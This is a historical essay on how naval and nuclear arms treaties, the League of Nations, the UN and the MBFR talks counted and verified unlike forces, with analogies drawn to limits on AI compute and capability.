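The treaty that the powers signed in London on 22 April 1930 avoided the question of how many tons of one class equalled a ton of another. It divided cruisers by the size of their guns and gave each class its own total. The limits for the end of 1936, from NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, are in tons of standard displacement:

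| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

Separate totals also made it easier to settle with Japan, whose navy wanted 70% of American strength while the Americans wanted to hold it to 60%. Japan got 60% of American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. Its total across the four classes was just under 70% of America's. The United States also agreed not to complete the last two of its eighteen heavy cruisers until after the treaty expired, so Japan would have at least 68% of American tonnage in that class while the treaty lasted.

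The negotiators could not avoid exchange rates completely. Countries could transfer tonnage ton for ton between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10% of the receiving class's tonnage. Stimson had wanted the yardstick to govern such transfers. The United States could also replace each of its last three heavy cruisers, of about 10,000 tons, with 15,166 tons of light cruisers. This valued a ton of light cruiser at 0.66 of a ton of heavy cruiser.

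That figure seems to come from subtracting tonnage totals, not from any study of gunnery. If the United States had made all three exchanges, it would have had 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers and 188,998 tons of light ones, a total of 338,998 tons compared with Britain's 339,000.

Even these rules needed clarifying after the treaty was signed. In May and June 1930 the American government asked Japan and Britain to confirm that the word "category" in one article also meant "sub-category". Without that reading, a country might have replaced worn-out light cruisers with heavy ones.

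### How the weights decide who is ahead

A simple yardstick shows why the two governments could not agree on a formula. The calculation below is an illustration, and neither government used it to set the limits. It counts heavy cruisers at full tonnage, multiplies the tonnage of light cruisers by a weight, adds the two, and ignores age:

| Value of a light-cruiser ton | United States | British Commonwealth | Who is ahead |
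|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (plain tonnage) | 323,500 | 339,000 | Britain by 15,500 |
| 0.96 (Jones) | 317,760 | 331,312 | Britain by 13,552 |
| 0.66 (the treaty's exchange rate) | 274,710 | 273,652 | United States by 1,058 |
| 0.50 | 251,750 | 242,900 | United States by 8,850 |
| 0.34 (MacDonald's highest estimate, if a small cruiser weighs 6,500 tons) | 228,790 | 212,148 | United States by 16,642 |

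Britain is ahead at any weight above 0.68, and the United States is ahead at any weight below it. Some of the experts' estimates were above 0.68 and others were below, so either government could have argued that the treaty left it behind.

Discounts for age would have widened the disagreement. With Jones's factors of 0.96 for guns and 0.6 for age, a 5,000-ton light cruiser at the end of its life counts as 2,880 tons, so a new 10,000-ton heavy cruiser equals about three and a half of them. With a factor of 0.5 for guns and the Board's 0.5 for age, the light cruiser counts as 1,250 tons, and the heavy cruiser equals eight of them.

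A combined score for AI models would raise the same argument over how to weight its components. Separate limits for each skill would avoid that argument, as separate totals did in London, but governments would still have to agree on how to measure each skill. The London negotiators already had standard displacement as a measure, and gun calibre was easy to define.

The Washington and London limits both expired at the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Japan objected mainly to the ratio itself, not to how tons were counted. Many Japanese officers had resented the Washington ratio from the start, and by March 1929 the navy's leaders had approved a report that named the United States and Britain as Japan's main enemies and suggested abandoning the treaty's limits. In *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, Andrade found that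 naval disarmament was less likely to succeed the deeper the antagonism between the countries. A better formula for comparing cruisers would not have made Japan's navy accept a smaller fleet than its rivals had.

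## How did nuclear treaties count weapons that differed?

The American and Soviet nuclear forces differed even more than the cruisers over which Britain and the United States had disagreed. In November 1969 the two governments opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) to limit the weapons each could use to strike the other's territory. Over the next two decades they negotiated three sets of limits on those weapons and one on the size of nuclear tests. Each time, they agreed on the main numbers before they had finished agreeing on how to count.

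### Two arsenals with no common unit

The United States and the Soviet Union both had intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos on land, ballistic missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a State Department history, describes how their forces differed. During the first round of talks, the Soviet ICBM force grew from about 1,000 to about 1,500 missiles, some of them huge. The United States had built no additional long-range missiles since 1967, but it was fitting its existing ones with several warheads each. It also had far more bombers.

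Negotiators measured a missile's size by its throw-weight, the combined weight of its warheads, the mechanism that releases them, and any decoys. A missile with more throw-weight can carry more or bigger warheads, but whether it does depends on its design. The United States had smaller missiles but gained a lead in warheads by using multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which are warheads that one missile can send to separate targets.

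Accuracy mattered at least as much. A warhead's power to destroy a silo is roughly proportional to Y^(2/3) ÷ d², where Y is its explosive power and d is its typical miss distance. Halving the miss distance helps as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. A satellite can measure the width of a silo but not the accuracy of the missile inside, and none of the treaties limited accuracy directly. American experts argued for years about whether more capable Soviet missiles could destroy the American ones in a surprise attack. In 1976 a panel called Team B gave an alarming answer. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) argues instead that the outcome of such an attack was so uncertain that the theoretical ability to launch it probably could not have brought Moscow any political gain.

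Which country was ahead depended on what one counted. The table uses the figures for November 1978 that both governments later accepted, from FAS (1979), the Federation of American Scientists:

| Weapons counted | United States | Soviet Union | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 | Soviet Union by 344 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 | Soviet Union by 294 |
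| Launchers of missiles with MIRVs | 1,046 | 704 | United States by 342 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 | United States by 418 |
| All launchers and bombers | 2,284 | 2,504 | Soviet Union by 220 |

### SALT I froze what satellites could see

The talks made slow progress on offensive weapons. The former Soviet negotiator Nazarkin (2021) recounts that in May 1971, after a year and a half, the two governments agreed to concentrate on a permanent treaty limiting missile defences and to add only some restrictions on offensive missiles. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed both agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

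The offensive agreement was to last five years. It counted launchers, meaning silos and submarine launch tubes, because satellites could photograph them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) notes that the two sides checked compliance by satellite, without inspectors on the ground. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its missiles from them.

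The Interim Agreement barred both sides from starting to build new silos after 1 July 1972, but it contained no totals for ICBMs. The history in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021) gives the American figure as 1,054 and the Soviet one as "an estimated" 1,618. The agreement did set limits for submarines, allowing the United States to go from 656 launch tubes to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, provided that each retired an older launcher for every tube it added. Together, the ICBMs and existing tubes made frozen totals of 1,710 American launchers and 2,358 Soviet ones.

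The Soviet Union accepted a freeze on its silos without officially stating how many it had. It later reported 2,348 launchers for November 1978, ten fewer than the Americans had counted in 1972, so the satellite counts had evidently been accurate. Both sides could check the number of launchers, and it meant much the same in either country, even though it was a poor guide to military strength.

The agreement left out a great deal:

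- It did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on a missile.
- It did not cover mobile ICBMs. The United States wanted to ban them because they would be hard to verify, but the Soviet Union refused, and the American delegation could only announce that it would consider deploying them inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.
- It did not count the submarines of America's allies. The Soviet Union claimed the right to build more if those allies did, and the United States rejected the claim.

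It also barred both sides from converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but they could not agree on what made a missile heavy. The American delegation said it regretted this and announced its own definition, based on volume. The Soviet Union later replaced many of its SS-11 missiles with the much larger SS-19, which went against the American definition but broke no agreed rule.

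The negotiators could define precise measures when they wanted to. To limit the radars that guide interceptors, they defined a radar's "potential" in the missile defence treaty as its average emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres. They capped most new radars of the relevant kind at three million, but exempted radars that track objects in space. Like training compute, this measure was a proxy built from two engineering quantities.

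### The Senate asks for equality

Many American politicians disliked the unequal numbers. Senator Henry Jackson proposed an amendment urging the president to seek a treaty that would allow the United States at least as many intercontinental weapons as the Soviet Union. The Senate passed the amendment by 56 votes to 35 in September 1972.

Jackson changed his definition of equality during the debate. *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), by the arms control scholar Michael Krepon, collects his statements. Early in August, Jackson wanted the two sides to have the same number of land-based and sea-based missiles. A week later he wanted equal launchers, "taking into account of throw-weight", and by September he was including bombers. On the 1978 figures, the Soviet Union led by 638 launchers counting only missiles, and by 220 counting bombers as well. Adjusting for throw-weight would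 have widened the Soviet lead again. Krepon thinks the vagueness was deliberate, because it let Jackson decide later whether a president had met his standard.

In response to the demand for equality, the next treaty gave both sides the same ceilings on a few broad categories of weapons and let each choose its own mix within them. The demand did not lead to a formula for military strength.

### SALT II counted by type

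President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the main ceilings at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each side could have up to 2,400 launchers and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry MIRVs. It became clear only afterwards that they disagreed about whether a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, counted towards the 2,400, and about how to treat cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft. They had also not settled how to check the limit on MIRVs. A year later, the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) had a separate protocol for that problem. President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the finished treaty in June 1979, four and a half years after Vladivostok.

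The MIRV limit was hard to check because a missile with one warhead can look just like a missile with six once it is in its silo. But missile tests are visible, and radio signals from a missile in flight reveal how it releases its warheads. The negotiators therefore agreed that once either side had tested a missile type with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as having them, whatever it carried. A similar rule covered launchers. In two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, silos for different missiles looked too much alike, so the parties counted all of them as MIRV launchers.

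The rule was designed to overcount. A party that kept single-warhead missiles of a MIRV type lost part of its allowance, but the other side no longer had to look inside silos. The rule also gave both countries a reason to be careful about what they tested.

A limit on warheads per missile needed a similar fix. The treaty froze each type of missile at the highest number of warheads it had carried in a test, but the United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven and deployed it with no more than three. For 550 missiles, that meant counting 3,850 warheads instead of 1,650. The United States promised not to test or deploy the missile with more than three. The negotiators also anticipated that a missile could simulate releasing ten warheads while actually releasing five, so the treaty counted each simulated release as a warhead. FAS's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the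 Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979) contains these provisions and many others like them.

Some of SALT II's rules fixed problems in SALT I. The earlier agreement had let each side enlarge a silo's dimensions by 10% to 15%, but a silo that grows by 15% in both diameter and depth gains 52% in volume. SALT II capped the increase in volume at 32%, which is what a 15% increase in diameter alone would give. It also defined a heavy missile, which SALT I had not done, as one larger than the heaviest light missile that either side had deployed at signing. That missile was the SS-19, so the missile that had caused the trouble still counted as light.

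When the parties could not find a way to count a weapon, they banned it or dealt with it outside the treaty. The Soviet SS-16, an ICBM, seemed to share parts with the shorter-range SS-20, and the United States feared that it could not tell the two apart. The Soviet Union therefore agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16. The Backfire bomber stayed outside the ceilings, but Brezhnev confirmed to Carter at their June 1979 meeting that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year.

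For the first time, the parties also agreed on a database, which is the source of the table above. According to FAS, the United States neither required nor relied on the Soviet figures to check compliance. The database was meant to show that both sides were applying the definitions the same way. If the Soviet Union had listed 1,300 ICBM launchers while American satellites detected 1,398, the governments would have known they disagreed about what a launcher was. A shared list of training runs could serve the same purpose for a compute cap, but only if each side had its own estimate to compare it with.

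The treaty never entered into force. Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both sides then promised to respect its limits. In 1984 and 1985 President Ronald Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking that promise, and in May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer base its decisions on the SALT limits.

In one dispute, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a precise definition of a new missile but disagreed about the measurements needed to apply it. Each side could introduce one new type of ICBM, and a missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5% from that of an existing type. The Soviet Union called its SS-25 a modernised SS-13. The United States thought the SS-25's throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by much more than 5%, and called it a forbidden second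 new type.

### START I gave every missile a fixed number of warheads

Reagan's government wanted the next treaty to limit warheads and throw-weight as well as launchers. In 1982 it proposed limiting each side to about 5,000 missile warheads. By its own account, this would have required nearly equal cuts, of 2,400 Soviet warheads and 2,452 American ones. But a second phase would have limited each side's total throw-weight to that of the existing American ICBMs, about 4 million pounds or 1,800 tonnes (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The Soviet Union had several times as much, so it would have made nearly all the cuts in that phase.

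Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in principle on 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers at Reykjavik in October 1986. Their negotiators then spent almost five years on the details. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, kept both figures and set a throw-weight limit of 3,600 tonnes, twice what Washington had first proposed. The Soviet Union had about 6,600 tonnes at the time and the United States about 2,400, so the equal limit required cuts only from the Soviet Union.

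The 6,000 limit in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* applied to warheads "attributed" to missiles and bombers. A data annex gave each existing missile type a fixed number of warheads, and every missile of that type counted as carrying that number. Inspectors could open a sample of missiles to check that none carried more.

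New types needed a rule too, because a country could test a large missile with a few warheads and add more later. For most new types the number could not be lower than a floor that depended on the missile's size:

floor = 40% of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest warhead tested on that type, rounded down

A missile with a throw-weight of 2,000 kg and a lightest warhead of 150 kg would have a floor of five warheads. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 800 kg, and 800 ÷ 150 rounds down to 5. The missile would count as five warheads even if its owner had tested it with two, because here the treaty counted what a missile could plausibly carry.

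Bombers counted for far fewer warheads than they could carry, since they take hours to reach their targets, must get past air defences, and are poorly suited to a surprise attack. A bomber with bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it carried. American bombers with long-range cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, up to 150 aircraft, although the treaty let them carry twenty. Soviet ones counted as eight, up to 180 aircraft, and could carry sixteen. Each bomber beyond those numbers counted at its full load.

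| Illustrative American force | Warheads the treaty counts | Weapons it could carry |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| 100 bombers with cruise missiles | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 100 bombers with 16 bombs each | 100 | 1,600 |
| Total | 6,000 | 8,500 |

This force would exactly meet the limit while having over 40% more weapons than the headline figure. The count could also be too high. Russian heavy missiles counted as carrying ten warheads each, although some carried only one, according to armscontrol.ru.

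Both governments knew that the score they had chosen did not equal the number of weapons, and each could compute the other's score. The discount for bombers also reflected a judgement that a missile warhead was more dangerous than a bomb on an aircraft. In that sense, the treaty contained the kind of exchange rate that naval experts had failed to work out in 1929. It was easier to accept because each side could see the whole agreement, including the throw-weight limit that the United States wanted and the discount that suited its larger bomber fleet.

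START I also defined when a weapon began to count. A missile counted when it first left the factory. A silo counted once workers had dug the hole and poured the concrete, or twelve months after digging began, whichever came first. An AI agreement would need an equally specific rule for when a model begins to count, whether at the start of training, when a particular copy is saved, or on release.

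### A line for nuclear tests, and no agreed way to measure it

The limit on nuclear tests is the closest parallel to the AI question, because the parties set a numerical limit first and agreed on how to measure it sixteen years later. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow in July 1974, forbids underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tons of TNT. It supplemented a 1963 treaty that had already driven most testing underground.

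The 150-kiloton limit was a real restriction. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) records that between 1969 and 1973 the United States set off seven devices above that limit, according to media reports, and the Soviet Union set off eighteen, by its own official count. These tests helped both countries develop large new warheads. The ban took effect only on 31 March 1976, so each had almost two years to finish the tests it most wanted.

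The parties also had to close a loophole, because a "peaceful" explosion, perhaps to dig a canal, could double as a weapon test. A companion treaty applied the same 150-kiloton limit to individual peaceful explosions. Negotiating that treaty took six rounds over 18 months, according to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, and Ford did not send either treaty to the Senate until it was ready.

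Both governments knew that designers cannot predict a new device's yield (its explosive energy) exactly, so a test could exceed the limit by accident. The Soviet side raised the idea of an understanding about such mistakes, and the two governments later agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not be a violation, though either side could ask for consultations. The understanding, which FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* prints in full, did not specify how many kilotons counted as "slight".

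### How seismologists estimated a yield

Neither side could put instruments at the other's test site, so each relied on seismometers thousands of kilometres away. An underground explosion sends out waves like those from an earthquake. Seismologists convert the size of the first waves to arrive into a magnitude, m, on a logarithmic scale where a rise of one unit means waves ten times as large. They then convert m into a yield, Y, in kilotons, with a formula fitted to explosions of known size.

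The formula depends on the place. Beneath the American site in Nevada, the upper part of the Earth's mantle is hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold, rigid rock that transmits the waves well. The rock immediately around the device matters too, including its density and how much water it holds. Formulas close to these fit explosions in hard or water-soaked rock at the two sites:

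Nevada: m = 4.05 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

Suppose American seismometers record a Soviet test of magnitude 6.0. With the Nevada formula, an analyst subtracts 4.05 and divides by 0.75 to get 2.6. The yield is then 10^2.6, or about 400 kilotons, a gross violation. With the Semipalatinsk formula, the analyst subtracts 4.45 instead and gets about 2.07. The yield is then about 117 kilotons, which is legal.

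| Magnitude | Yield by the Nevada formula | Yield by the Semipalatinsk formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | 158 kt | 46 kt |
| 6.0 | 398 kt | 117 kt |
| 6.1 | 541 kt | 158 kt |
| 6.2 | 736 kt | 215 kt |

The wrong formula gives a yield 3.4 times as large from the same seismic reading. This bias made only the Soviet tests look too large, and adding seismometers would not have corrected it.

Random error added further uncertainty. If a magnitude is uncertain by plus or minus 0.2, the yield is uncertain by a factor of 1.85, so even with the right formula, a reading of 6.0 could correspond to a yield anywhere from 63 to 216 kilotons.

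The negotiators had foreseen the problem, and a protocol to the 1974 treaty required the two countries to exchange data on the geology of their test sites and the yields of some tests, so that each could calibrate its formula. But the exchange would take place only when they ratified the treaty, and for many years neither did. By the 1980s the American government was reluctant to ratify a treaty it could not verify well. Verification was difficult partly because the government lacked the data it would receive only on ratification.

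### Accusations, then a joint experiment

Both countries announced in 1976 that they would observe the limit anyway. American analysts knew that the Nevada formula exaggerated Soviet yields and corrected for it, but they disagreed about the size of the correction. With a small correction, some Soviet tests appeared to exceed 150 kilotons. In January 1984 Reagan told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Many seismologists outside the government thought that its correction was too small and that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. In 1986 American intelligence agencies revised their method, which lowered their estimates.

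The administration wanted to measure yield directly, preferably by the hydrodynamic method, which uses a cable in a hole drilled close to the device. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. This avoids the uncertainty about the Earth's deeper layers, but inspectors have to work beside the device. The Soviet Union preferred to improve seismic methods.

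In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each team used both the hydrodynamic method and seismometers. For the first time, the Americans could match the seismic magnitude of a Semipalatinsk explosion with a yield they had measured themselves.

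The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment's success with leading to ratification. In June 1990 the governments finished a new protocol that provides for hydrodynamic measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, on-site inspection of those above 35, and seismic monitoring. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, but by then it had little left to regulate. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test that October, and the United States stopped testing in September 1992.

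The limit had therefore operated for more than fourteen years without an agreed way to measure compliance, and there is no good evidence that either side made a large breach. Both countries had wanted big tests before 1974, so this weakens the claim that a limit cannot last without a common metric. But neither country had much chance to hide a big test. A 500-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk would have registered a seismic magnitude of about 6.5, and no plausible formula could have converted that to 150 kilotons. Without an agreed metric, small breaches remained possible, and a long argument about them helped keep the treaty unratified.

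### Number first, details later

| Limit | Main number agreed | Still unsettled then | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I freeze on launchers | 1972 | What a heavy missile was; official Soviet totals | 1979 |
| SALT II ceilings | 1974 | Cruise missiles, the Backfire bomber, checks on MIRVs | 1979 |
| Threshold on nuclear tests | 1974 | How to measure yield at the other side's site | 1990 |
| START I ceilings | 1986 | Bombers with cruise missiles, new missile types | 1991 |

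In all four cases leaders had a number before their experts had finished the definitions, and the number gave the experts something specific to define. Negotiators would probably not have written a rule about rehearsed warhead releases before there was a limit on warheads. But each side could make a rough measurement for itself, from satellites or seismometers, before it accepted a limit. The two sides agreed only later that their measurements meant the same thing. So the record does not support signing a limit on something that neither party can observe at all.

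Unlike a missile silo, which is large, fixed and slow to build, a trained model is a file that somebody can copy in minutes. The closest equivalent to a silo is a large data centre, but satellite images of one reveal no more about the model inside than images of a silo revealed about its warheads. A type rule could help by assigning every version of a base model the highest score that any version had achieved, so that a developer could not escape a cap by presenting a weakened one. However, START I's list of existing types contained only six American missiles and twelve Soviet ones, and each took years to develop. Developers can make a new version of a model in days, and somebody would have to decide whether it was a new type.

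Disputes over yield were also easier to settle than disputes over capability would be. An explosion releases a definite amount of energy, so a closer instrument could show which formula was right. Training compute is also a definite quantity, and inspectors inside a data centre could in principle calibrate estimates made from outside. No instrument measures a model's true ability. A joint experiment could show that two laboratories get the same score, as the joint testing exercises have tried to do, but not that the score is right.

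Only two governments had to agree, and they had similar satellites and weapons. An AI agreement between the United States and China alone is plausible, but American developers are private companies, and people in third countries can improve models with open weights.

The biggest difference with AI is probably how fast it changes. START's negotiators could spend almost five years on counting rules because warheads changed little between 1986 and 1991. The 150-kiloton limit stayed meaningful for sixteen years while experts argued about formulas. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would rise about 3,000-fold in five years, and a cap set at the beginning would be far below ordinary practice by the end. An AI limit would need at least a rough counting rule within months, and some way to revise it without a new treaty. SALT had a modest version of such a revision process, a standing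 commission in which the two sides met regularly to discuss compliance and agree on procedures.

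## What happened when agreed figures were demanded first?

In the nuclear talks, leaders usually chose a number first and left their experts to work out how to count. In three other negotiations, at the League of Nations, at the United Nations and in Vienna, some governments wanted an agreed way to compare forces before anyone cut them. None of these talks led to any cuts, but the governments disagreed about a great deal besides figures, so the failures don't show that demanding agreed figures first blocks agreement.

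### The League's questionnaire

In December 1925 the Council of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, appointed a Preparatory Commission for a general disarmament conference. The Commission first met in May 1926 and passed technical questions to two sub-committees, one for the armed forces and one for economic matters, according to Hansard (1927), the record of British parliamentary debates. It started from a questionnaire rather than a draft treaty (Hansard, 1926). One question asked what standards could be used to compare countries' armaments, such as numbers, length of service, equipment or expenditure. Time magazine remarked that even the word "disarmament" meant nothing in international negotiation until somebody defined it.

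By July 1926 a majority of the naval sub-committee had decided that navies should be compared by tonnage alone, whatever types of ship they had. William Bridgeman, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament that this contradicted the principles of the Washington treaty (Hansard, 1926). He said the vote concerned only methods of comparison and did not affect Britain's naval programme. The experts had chosen a common measure by majority vote, but they could not make Britain accept it.

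The Commission took until December 1930 to finish a draft treaty, the League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930). It would have limited each country's "average daily effectives", the total days its soldiers serve in a year divided by the number of days in the year. An army that trains 300,000 conscripts for four months each would therefore count the same as an army of 100,000 professionals who serve all year.

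The unit was clear and any government could calculate it, but it left out trained reserves. After five years the conscript army would have trained 1.5 million men, while the professional army might still have the same 100,000. Germany objected because the peace treaty of 1919 limited it to 100,000 long-service soldiers, while France could call up millions of former conscripts. The draft also left the limits blank for the conference to fill in.

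The conference opened in Geneva in February 1932. A month later, the League of Nations' *Co-ordinating Table of the Draft Convention and of the Propositions* (1932) noted that delegations had still not withdrawn all their reservations about the draft. The main dispute was political. Germany wanted the same rights to arm as other countries, and France wanted security guarantees before it would disarm. Germany walked out in October 1933, nine months after Hitler came to power. The conference continued for another year, and the last minutes of its steering committee in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents* (1936) date from November 1934.

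A better unit of measurement would not have settled the quarrel between France and Germany. Governments were not especially secretive, since 60 states reported their defence spending for the League's armaments yearbook between 1925 and 1931. The technical work may have done harm by taking so long. France and Germany were on better terms in 1926 than in 1932, so a conference in the 1920s might have been more likely to succeed.

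### Comparing military budgets at the United Nations

In 1973 the Soviet Union proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council cut their military budgets by 10% and give part of the savings to poorer countries. The proposal failed, but the General Assembly asked experts how to compare budgets. According to United Nations (2010), the experts drew up a standard reporting form in 1976 and tested it on 14 countries. From 1981 the Assembly asked every member to fill it in each year. The form has a column for each part of the armed forces and rows for operating costs, purchases and construction, and research.

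Countries also pay different prices, so in 1982 the experts recommended price indexes and purchasing power parities for military goods. A purchasing power parity is the exchange rate at which two currencies buy the same things. Suppose Country A spends $10 billion and Country B spends 4 billion crowns, and banks exchange a crown for a dollar. Each spends half on soldiers and half on tanks:

| | Country A | Country B |
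|---|---|---|
| Cost of a soldier for a year | $20,000 | 4,000 crowns |
| Cost of a tank | $2 million | 1 million crowns |
| Soldiers | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| Tanks bought | 2,500 | 2,000 |

At the bank exchange rate, A spends two and a half times as much as B. At A's prices, B's forces would cost $14 billion, 40% more than A's. At B's prices, A's forces would cost 3.5 billion crowns, and B's cost only 14% more. Even with perfect information, the experts would have had to choose whose prices to use.

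A group of experts worked on these calculations from 1983 to 1985, but only for the states that had agreed to take part, according to *Reduction of Military Budgets* (1986) from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. A separate UN commission was negotiating principles for cutting budgets. By 1986 it had agreed on almost all of them, but Western countries insisted that budgets be comparable and open before negotiations on cuts could begin. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, opposed this condition, and the dispute delayed the final text until 1989.

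The Soviet proposal, like an equal percentage cut in compute, required consistent accounts within each country but no way to compare countries. It also required honest budgets, which the Soviet Union did not publish. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that military spending was 77.3 billion roubles, almost four times the previously published figure. Western governments therefore had a good reason to demand openness, but a weaker reason to demand comparable figures.

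An average of only 23 countries a year filled in the form during the 1980s and 32 during the 1990s, although 124 had done so at least once by 2010. The United Nations doubts that secrecy was the main reason so few reported, because many governments that didn't report gave their budgets to researchers or international lenders. They may have seen no point in the form or lacked the staff to complete it.

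No cuts followed even after the commission adopted its principles in 1989. The General Assembly gradually came to describe the reports as a way to build trust rather than a step towards reductions. The form still exists for that purpose, as UNODA's *Military Expenditure* explains. Comparable reporting survived in this case without leading to a limit.

### How many soldiers did the Warsaw Pact have?

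The clearest case of a dispute over data is the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks, which twelve NATO countries and seven Warsaw Pact members opened in Vienna on 30 October 1973. The talks covered troops in West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. NATO wanted each alliance to come down to about 700,000 ground troops in that area. The Pact said the two sides were already roughly equal and proposed that both cut their forces by about 17%.

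NATO thought the Pact had far more troops. Brady (1981), in *Negotiating European Security*, gives its first estimate as 925,000, compared with 777,000 for NATO. The Pact published no figures until June 1976, and its total was much lower than NATO's revised estimate:

| Warsaw Pact forces on 1 January 1976 | NATO's estimate | The Pact's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | More than 960,000 | 805,000 |
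| Air force personnel | 200,000 | 182,300 |
| Cut needed to reach 700,000 ground troops | More than 260,000 | 105,000 |

(FAS gives the Pact's figure for ground troops as 815,000, but only 805,000 fits the total that the Pact declared.)

In June 1978 the Pact accepted the 700,000 ceiling, provided that NATO accepted its figures. The two sides agreed on the limit but not on how many soldiers the Pact would have to withdraw. Both updated their figures in 1980, but the gap between them was still about 150,000.

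Part of the gap may have come from different counting rules. NATO counted everyone in army uniform, while the Pact counted people who did jobs that armies normally do. A uniformed soldier who spent his service building civilian roads might therefore count for NATO but not for the Pact. NATO asked for a breakdown by division to find out where the figures diverged, and the Pact replied that NATO was trying to get information about how Pact forces were organised.

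A ceiling does not require agreement on a starting figure if inspectors can count what remains after the cuts. But NATO could not count soldiers. *MBFR Options* (Hill, 1983), a paper the State Department sent to the White House, explained that American intelligence had no direct way to do so. Analysts identified units and estimated how many men each contained. They expected to notice new combat divisions quickly, but doubted they would promptly notice several tens of thousands of extra men spread among existing units.

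NATO could watch Pact soldiers leave, however. If both sides agreed on the starting figure, it could subtract the departures to find out how many remained. If NATO's estimate of 960,000 was right but it accepted the Pact's figure of 805,000, the Pact could withdraw 105,000 men in front of observers and claim to have reached 700,000 when it still had 855,000. NATO would have cut its own forces to 700,000. The demand for data was partly a substitute for inspections that neither side thought the other would allow.

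### Was the data a pretext?

The Pact called the dispute a bogus issue that NATO used to delay serious talks. CIA (1980), a translation of a secret Polish report, shows that Soviet officers said much the same in private. General Nikolai Chervov told a Polish delegation in Moscow in March 1980 that the real cause of the deadlock was NATO's wish for military superiority.

The same report shows that the Pact considered the political effect of its figures. Soviet officers suggested that Poland declare a new category of about 13,000 men, perhaps from its aviation schools, whom the talks had so far left out. They insisted that the declaration not imply that anyone had concealed these men, because that would confirm NATO's accusations. The Poles agreed only to consider it. The 13,000 men would have closed less than a tenth of the gap. The report does not prove that the original figures were deliberately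 false, but it does show that the Pact could not easily correct a figure once NATO had accused it of lying.

NATO's figures, too, were partly negotiated. CIA's *Intelligence and the MBFR Talks* refers to the bureaucratic process by which the allies agreed on estimates. Another CIA document records that Washington told its delegation to one conference to register a formal reservation if the other allies voted for totals materially higher than those agreed in June.

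Both sides could also accept a deadlock. Brady writes that the Nixon administration used the talks to resist Senate pressure to bring American troops home, since it made little sense to give up soldiers it could bargain with. The Pact had agreed to the talks mainly in return for a European security conference, which it wanted more. Christoph Bluth, who studied Eastern archives, found that the Pact hoped to preserve its advantages and constrain West German forces. The data dispute was real, but it also gave two reluctant alliances a respectable reason not to agree.

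### The West drops its condition

On 5 December 1985 NATO stopped insisting on agreed figures before signature. Under its proposal, the United States would withdraw 5,000 soldiers and the Soviet Union 11,500, and neither alliance would increase its forces for three years (Reagan Library, 1985). The Los Angeles Times' *West Proposes Military Pullback for Central Europe* reported that after the withdrawals the two sides would exchange detailed data on every battalion, and each could carry out 30 inspections a year to check the other's numbers. The British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, told Parliament that prior agreement on data had been "the principal stumbling block" for many years (Hansard, 1985).

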